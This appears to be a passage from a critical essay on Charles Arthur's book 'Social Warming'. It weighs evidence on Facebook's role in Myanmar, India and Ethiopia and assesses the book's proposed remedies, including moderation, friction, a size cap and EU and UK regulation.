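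Facebook also gave publishers a financial reason to chase engagement. Its Instant Articles program let them earn advertising money from articles that opened inside Facebook. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar (full series)* (2023) describes how the program replaced much of the country's online news with inflammatory clickbait. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that legitimate news organisations ran six of the ten websites with the most Facebook engagement in Myanmar in 2015, two of the ten a year after the program opened there, and none by 2018. This fits Arthur's account of how advertising rewards outrage. However, the number of people online was also growing rapidly, and new users may have had different tastes.

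We can't tell from any of this how many more people read anti-Rohingya posts in 2017 because of ranking. To find out, researchers would need Facebook's records of what each user saw and why. They could then compare the reach of the army's posts with the reach they would have had in a chronological feed.

Lawsuits might have made such records public, but the American litigation is still about whether Meta can be sued at all. Two Rohingya women claim that algorithms Facebook introduced in 2009 contributed to the destruction of their villages. They lost in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and asked the full court to rehear the case. Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*, and it was pending in mid-2026. The dispute is over Section 230, the law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users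 post. A decision on Section 230 would not settle whether the algorithms did harm.

### The violence of 2012

Mass violence against the Rohingya began before smartphones and Facebook were common in Myanmar. David Madden, who founded a technology hub in Yangon, told PBS that conflict in Rakhine State displaced about 140,000 Rohingya in 2012, when Facebook had "a very small footprint" in the country. About 1% of the population was online then. The army had already driven more than 200,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 1978 and some 250,000 in 1991 and 1992.

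Arthur can reply that Facebook worsened a conflict it did not start. The phrase he used to The Hub, "latent antagonism", understates a conflict that had already displaced hundreds of thousands of people. But the reply is reasonable, because Facebook could have made the conflict worse without being necessary for it.

It is hard to show how much worse Facebook made the violence. Five times as many Rohingya fled in 2017 as lost their homes in 2012, but the later figure reflects a military campaign, and soldiers can burn villages without Facebook. Facebook more plausibly influenced civilians. The court found that Myanmar had done nothing to hold back civilians who joined the army's attacks, and years of posts describing the Rohingya as a threat could have made people more willing to join the attacks or approve of them.

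Myanmar also changed in too many other ways for a comparison of the country before and after Facebook to isolate Facebook's effect. Between 2011 and 2017, the government stopped censoring publications in advance, the country held its first openly contested general election in 25 years, and a new Rohingya armed group appeared. Comparing townships that got mobile coverage early with similar ones that got it late would be more informative.

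### Rumours without ranking

India, Arthur's other test case, is a useful comparison. In 2018 false rumours that child kidnappers were roaming the country spread on WhatsApp, a messaging service owned by Facebook. Mobs attacked strangers, and at least six people died in May and June, according to a Bloomberg count that Arthur cites. Few Indians owned a smartphone before 2013, but nearly a third did by June 2016.

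WhatsApp showed messages in the order they arrived rather than ranking them by engagement, and rumours spread because people forwarded them. It also carried no adverts, so the killings can't be blamed on the business model that Arthur calls the original sin. They support his claim that connecting many people very quickly is dangerous, but not his claim about ranking. They also don't meet the definition of social warming in his prologue, which requires platforms to amplify whatever holds attention.

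Some of the rumours in Myanmar also spread through private messages, which a chronological feed would not have stopped. In September 2017, chain messages on Facebook Messenger warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack them, while others warned Muslims of an attack by Buddhists.

### Ethiopia and the pandemic

Ethiopia raises a different problem for Arthur's definition, which also requires social networks to be ubiquitous. He told The Hub that internet access there was barely above North Korean levels. Even so, he said, the government shut the internet down when it feared political mobilisation, and politicians abroad used Facebook to present themselves as rivals to the country's rulers. He argues that the few people online influence everyone they know. If so, a network can do harm without being ubiquitous, and by the same reasoning he could blame Facebook for the violence in Myanmar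 in 2012.

The book's chapter on the Covid pandemic is further from the main argument, because misinformation about a disease can do harm without making anyone angry. Someone who believes a false story about a vaccine may quietly decide not to have it. Arthur told The Hub that he did not object to people arguing about whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory, or honestly opposing lockdowns. He was concerned about people who dehumanised Chinese scientists or called the other side evil. This connects the pandemic to social warming, but it leaves out the harm done by misinformation that doesn't make people angry.

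A Kenyan lawsuit over the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region may be a better test of the claim about ranking. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes the killing of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor. Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front. On 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead.

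His son Abrham Meareg, another Ethiopian named Fisseha Tekle and Kenya's Katiba Institute allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hateful content during the war. They filed the case in December 2022, and in April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear the case, which was due back in court on 12 November 2026. To prove amplification, the three would need to show how many people saw the posts because Facebook's software promoted them, and Meta holds those records.

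## The remedies the book proposes and how reviewers received it

Social networks in the United States may moderate what their users post, but the law rarely obliges them to. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a website is generally not liable for its users' posts, and it keeps that protection if it removes some posts and leaves others up. Congress was reacting to two libel cases that together left companies worse off if they moderated. In 1991 a court protected CompuServe, an online service that didn't review what it carried. In 1995 another court let a claim go ahead against its rival Prodigy because Prodigy moderated its message boards.

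Section 230 removed that penalty without requiring companies to moderate. A company can decide how much to spend on moderation, and other people are harmed if it spends too little. Arthur's definition of social warming includes this lack of restraint. Repealing the law would not supply the restraint, because the First Amendment protects most hateful or misleading speech and there would usually be nothing to sue over.

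The bookseller Porchlight lists the book's remedies as hiring more moderators, removing like counts and timestamps from posts, making sharing harder and limiting the size of networks. Arthur also proposes breaking up the largest companies, as the US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911. In a later interview with The Hub, he set the size limit at about 250 million users and argued that networks should be held responsible for the political adverts they carry. He also said that any law on ranking should deal with outcomes.

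### Changing what people share and see

Making posts harder to share weakens the loop because users pass on less outrage and the ranking software has fewer shares to count. In October 2020, before the US presidential election, Twitter began inviting people who pressed the retweet button to add a comment first. The company reported that sharing fell by 20 percent, but that nearly half of the added comments were one-word affirmations. Twitter dropped the change in December.

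WhatsApp had more success that year with a stricter rule that let users send a message on to only one chat at a time once it had been forwarded many times. The company reported a 70 percent fall in the number of these messages. A similar limit might have slowed the kidnapping rumours in India, where a few hours mattered.

Neither company measured hostility. Friction also has a drawback, because it slows accurate posts as well as false ones. In the Meta experiment that removed reshared posts, people saw less political news, including news from unreliable sources, and ended up knowing less about current events. The change had no notable effect on their political attitudes.

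Twitter's change lasted two months, which is a reason to consider making friction compulsory. *Superbloom* (Carr, 2025) describes a proposal by Brett Frischmann and Susan Benesch to require it by law, much as a city can set rules for a march. They think design rules would achieve more than antitrust or privacy law, because such rules change how people interact.

Hiding like counts is meant to change what people learn to write. If users express more extreme opinions when they can see only approval, as Konovalova and colleagues found, removing the display should help. Instagram tested hidden counts from 2019 and made them optional in 2021. However, people could still check the likes on their own posts, which were the feedback supposed to be causing the problem, and the ranking software could still use them. Facebook's researchers found no change in users' overall well-being, but that is little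 evidence about whether hostility changed.

Arthur's proposal about recommendations is better aimed at amplification. Porchlight quotes his example of a counterterrorism researcher who looked up an Islamist insurgency in the Philippines and then found their Facebook friend suggestions filled with extremists. Arthur asks whether the company could pause such suggestions, even if some people then had to look harder for a local running club. That inconvenience seems minor, given Facebook's own finding that its recommendation tools led to most of the joins to extremist groups. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2021 that Facebook would permanently stop recommending political groups, but journalists at The Markup found that it was still recommending them that month.

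### More moderators, and Speer's objection

More moderators would provide the restraint directly, by removing posts that the software would otherwise promote. In the opening of the book's chapter on regulation, published online as *Excerpt* (2021), Arthur complains that the networks employ very few people for their size. Facebook had 1.8 billion daily users and fewer than 60,000 staff, while Twitter had 190 million users and just over 5,000 staff.

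These figures come to at least 30,000 daily users per employee at Facebook and about 38,000 at Twitter. The comparison is rough because Facebook's staff also ran Instagram and WhatsApp, and neither total includes the contractors who do much of the moderation. Even so, Twitter was smaller than Arthur's proposed limit and doesn't appear to have been better staffed. The media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan argued in an interview with ProMarket that Facebook is too large for its efforts against hate speech to work. A larger network has more to moderate, but how many people it hires to do so is a financial decision.

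Arthur made a similar point about fact-checking in AI and Faith's *An Interview with Charles Arthur on the "Social Warming" of Truth*. He thought social media companies wanted fact-checking to work as long as it didn't get in the way of people using their networks. He compared this to two of Facebook's automated systems, one of which removed terrorist content while the other generated business pages for terrorists. His doubts look justified, since Meta announced in January 2025 that it was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful posts.

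Sean Speer, who interviewed Arthur for The Hub, raised the opposite worry, that moderators who target misinformation may also suppress ideas that are merely unpopular. His examples were the theory that Covid escaped from a laboratory and opinions on race, gender and sexuality that people once thought harmful. He asked whether moderation might produce conformity and hold back progress.

Arthur replied that moderators should know what they are trying to prevent. He said they should leave arguments alone but stop people from dehumanising others or encouraging harassment, and called these "fairly easy lines to draw". He was less certain about misinformation, but thought the networks were best placed to judge whether automated accounts were pushing a claim or people sincerely believed it.

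Arthur's rule could have prevented at least one mistake. For several months in 2021, Facebook removed claims that Covid was man-made, then reversed the policy. But the rule is harder to apply than he suggests. People on both sides of the argument over "trans women are women", his own example of a scissor statement, accuse the other side of denying who they are or putting them in danger. A moderator would have to take a side to decide which posts dehumanise someone.

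The rule would also leave most social warming untouched. A scissor statement need not dehumanise or harass anyone. Arthur's theory is about how small aggravations accumulate, and his moderators would allow nearly all of them.

### Political adverts

Arthur's argument that social networks should be responsible for political adverts as broadcasters are is partly wrong about American broadcasters. The law forbids them to censor a candidate's advert, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that they are therefore not liable for libel in such adverts. The argument works better for adverts in general, since a company that takes money for an advert can check it first.

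Arthur praised Twitter for refusing political adverts, but the company lifted its ban in 2023. A Kenyan commission threatened to suspend Facebook before the 2022 election, after campaigners showed that it had approved adverts calling for ethnic violence, but ministers said they would not shut it down. Arthur mistakenly believed that Kenya had cut Facebook off, or at least stopped it from running political adverts.

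The European Union has since imposed stricter rules, which from October 2025 required political adverts to carry a label and information about who paid for them. Meta and Google chose to stop selling political adverts in the EU. That removes one means of influence, but it doesn't affect the loop, because a politician's outrageous post can spread without payment.

### Break-up and the size cap

Arthur's most drastic remedies concern size and appear in the chapter on regulation, "Cutting the Problem Down to Size". The breakup of Standard Oil is an odd model for them. The court split the company into 34 parts because it had suppressed competition, and Americans went on to burn far more oil than before. Splitting Facebook could likewise leave several companies competing for the same attention with the same kind of ranking.

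The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta in 2020, seeking to break up the company over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. A judge dismissed the case in 2025 after a trial. According to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026), the judge ruled that Meta isn't a monopoly, and in October 2026 the FTC was asking an appeals court to revive the case. Meta opposes the appeal, as does the US Chamber of Commerce, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

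Even if the FTC won and separated the three services, Facebook alone would still have some 3 billion users. Stratechery's *The Social Epoch* puts the general objection well. It attributes Facebook's political problems to its size and drive for growth, but calls them "societal issues, not antitrust ones". A competition court has to decide whether users have alternatives, and even if they have many, all of them could still make people angry.

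Arthur proposed capping each social network at 250 million users, a figure he took from the size of Twitter and admitted was arbitrary. Under his plan, Facebook could cover the United States and Canada but would need a separate network for Europe and another for the Pacific.

Using the pair-counting argument, a network of 3 billion users has about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs. Twelve networks of 250 million have about 3.1 × 10¹⁶ each, or 3.75 × 10¹⁷ in total, which is a twelfth as many. In general, splitting *n* users into *k* equal networks leaves about 1/*k* of the pairs:

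*k* × (*n*/*k*)²/2 = (1/*k*) × *n*²/2

The cap would remove eleven-twelfths of the possible pairs but a much smaller share of real contacts. If each user interacts with 100 others, 90 of them in the same region, the number of active pairs would fall by only a tenth, from 150 billion to 135 billion. Many of the lost contacts would be friends and relatives abroad, and Arthur counts keeping in touch with family among the benefits of social networks.

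Pairs of users matter even less when the software fills feeds with posts from strangers. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports Meta's claim that friends' posts make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's feed and 5 percent of Instagram's. The figures help Meta's defence because they make its services look more like TikTok, but they also weaken the case for a cap. One inflammatory video could still reach 250 million people without any of them interacting with each other.

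The cap would also have done little for Myanmar. Facebook had far fewer than 250 million users there, and people inside the country wrote many of the worst posts, so those people and their readers in Myanmar would have stayed on the same network. More moderators who could read Burmese would have been a better remedy.

Kiwi Farms, Arthur's own example of a vicious small network, is further evidence against relying on small size to reduce harm. If a small network is harmful without moderation, and moderation can grow with a network's revenue, most of the benefit may come from moderation.

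In 2022, Arthur thought the forum Kiwi Farms had shut down. It came back, and in 2025 it and another forum, 4chan, sued the British regulator Ofcom in an American court over Britain's online safety rules.

A cap might still help against the international harassment campaigns Arthur describes, since strangers on different continents would find it harder to meet, though the most determined could open accounts on several networks.

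### Rules about outcomes

Speer asked Arthur whether governments should require companies to reveal their algorithms, as Elon Musk had suggested. Arthur thought this would be useless. Modern ranking relies on machine learning, and he said nobody can trace how such a system reaches a result. He compared it to asking people how they reached a decision. He thought an "army of geeks" with access to the code would produce nothing a regulator could use, so he preferred asking the companies what they were trying to achieve and legislating about the results.

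Arthur was too pessimistic about what outsiders could learn from the code. When Twitter published part of its ranking software in 2023, they could read the weight it gave to each reaction, though they couldn't reproduce its predictions. A predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Arthur wanted to know what the company was trying to achieve, and the weights show this. A regulator could demand them without understanding the rest of the system.

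A rule about outcomes works only if someone can measure the outcome. Arthur accepted that even engagement is hard to measure. Social temperature has no agreed measure, so a law against raising it would be impossible to enforce.

The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids this problem by regulating how companies manage risk. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, including to public debate and elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Arthur would ban networks above a certain size, whereas the EU gives them more duties.

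The EU has begun to apply the law to how platforms rank content. In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law. According to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026), officials think the recommendation algorithm risks exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". Of these cases, this one is closest to Arthur's complaint about amplification, although it concerns harm to individual users more than hostility between groups.

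Other cases have dealt with problems that are easier to measure. On 30 November, Meta avoided a fine by promising to make illegal posts easier to report. The EU's technology chief said reporting had taken up to 20 clicks (CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026)). Three days later, officials accused the company of failing to protect users from scam adverts, which had appeared billions of times in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) proposes that Meta verify its advertisers and train its human reviewers better. Meta can still contest the finding, and the maximum fine is 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

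Like Arthur's proposal for political adverts, these would have a company check the adverts it is paid to publish. A case about scam adverts is much easier to prove than one about anger, because investigators can count the adverts and the people who saw them.

Britain's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. Ofcom began enforcing its rules on illegal content in March 2025 and its main rules on children's safety that July. An earlier draft also covered some content that is legal but harmful to adults. Ministers removed that part in 2022 after critics objected, much as Speer did, that companies would suppress lawful opinions. The Act therefore covers threats and criminal harassment, but most of the everyday aggravation that Arthur describes is legal.

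### Reviewers and readers

Few full reviews by professional critics are easy to find. Poole wrote the longest, in the Guardian, Arthur's former employer. He disliked the title but praised the book as "coolly prosecutorial". The publisher, Oneworld, quotes that phrase on its sales page. It also quotes Booklist, an American magazine for librarians, which said Arthur brought a complex issue "into greater focus", and the Mirror, which called the book "a compelling account". Publishers choose the most flattering lines, so we can learn little from them about any reservations the critics had.

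Porchlight, which sells books and so has a reason to praise them, found the book fascinating and concentrated on its account of how networks profit from harmful behaviour. The most enthusiastic review, *Required Reading* on the Status-Q blog, calls the book "superb" and welcomes it as a rational explanation of how the networks work, rather than the shocker its dramatic cover suggested. None of this praise addresses whether the remedies would work.

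Readers' comments on Goodreads are more mixed. About two-thirds of the 195 ratings give the book four or five stars, and the average is 3.7. Several readers thought the chapter on Myanmar was the best part. Others complained that the book repeats itself. One estimated that 80 percent of it was about Facebook and said it told them over and over what they already knew. A reader in 2025 found the focus on Facebook dated. That criticism is fair now, since the EU's main case about ranking concerns TikTok, but Facebook was a reasonable choice for a book about Myanmar and the elections of 2016 and 2020.

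Readers' doubts about the remedies are more useful than the professional reviewers' praise. One reader was unsure that any of them would work in practice, and thought that people banned from a site would feel persecuted and gather elsewhere. Another made the same objection to shrinking the networks, and suspected that right-wing users who left for Gab and Parler, two smaller networks, had only formed tighter echo chambers. This is a particular problem for the size cap, which would create more small networks without ensuring that anyone moderated them.

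A third reader began the book worried about social media companies but, a third of the way through, was more worried about whoever would control them. Another objected that companies with a financial interest in what people see should not decide what counts as misinformation, even when they decide correctly. Arthur's reply to Speer doesn't answer this objection, because he left the judgement about misinformation to the networks.
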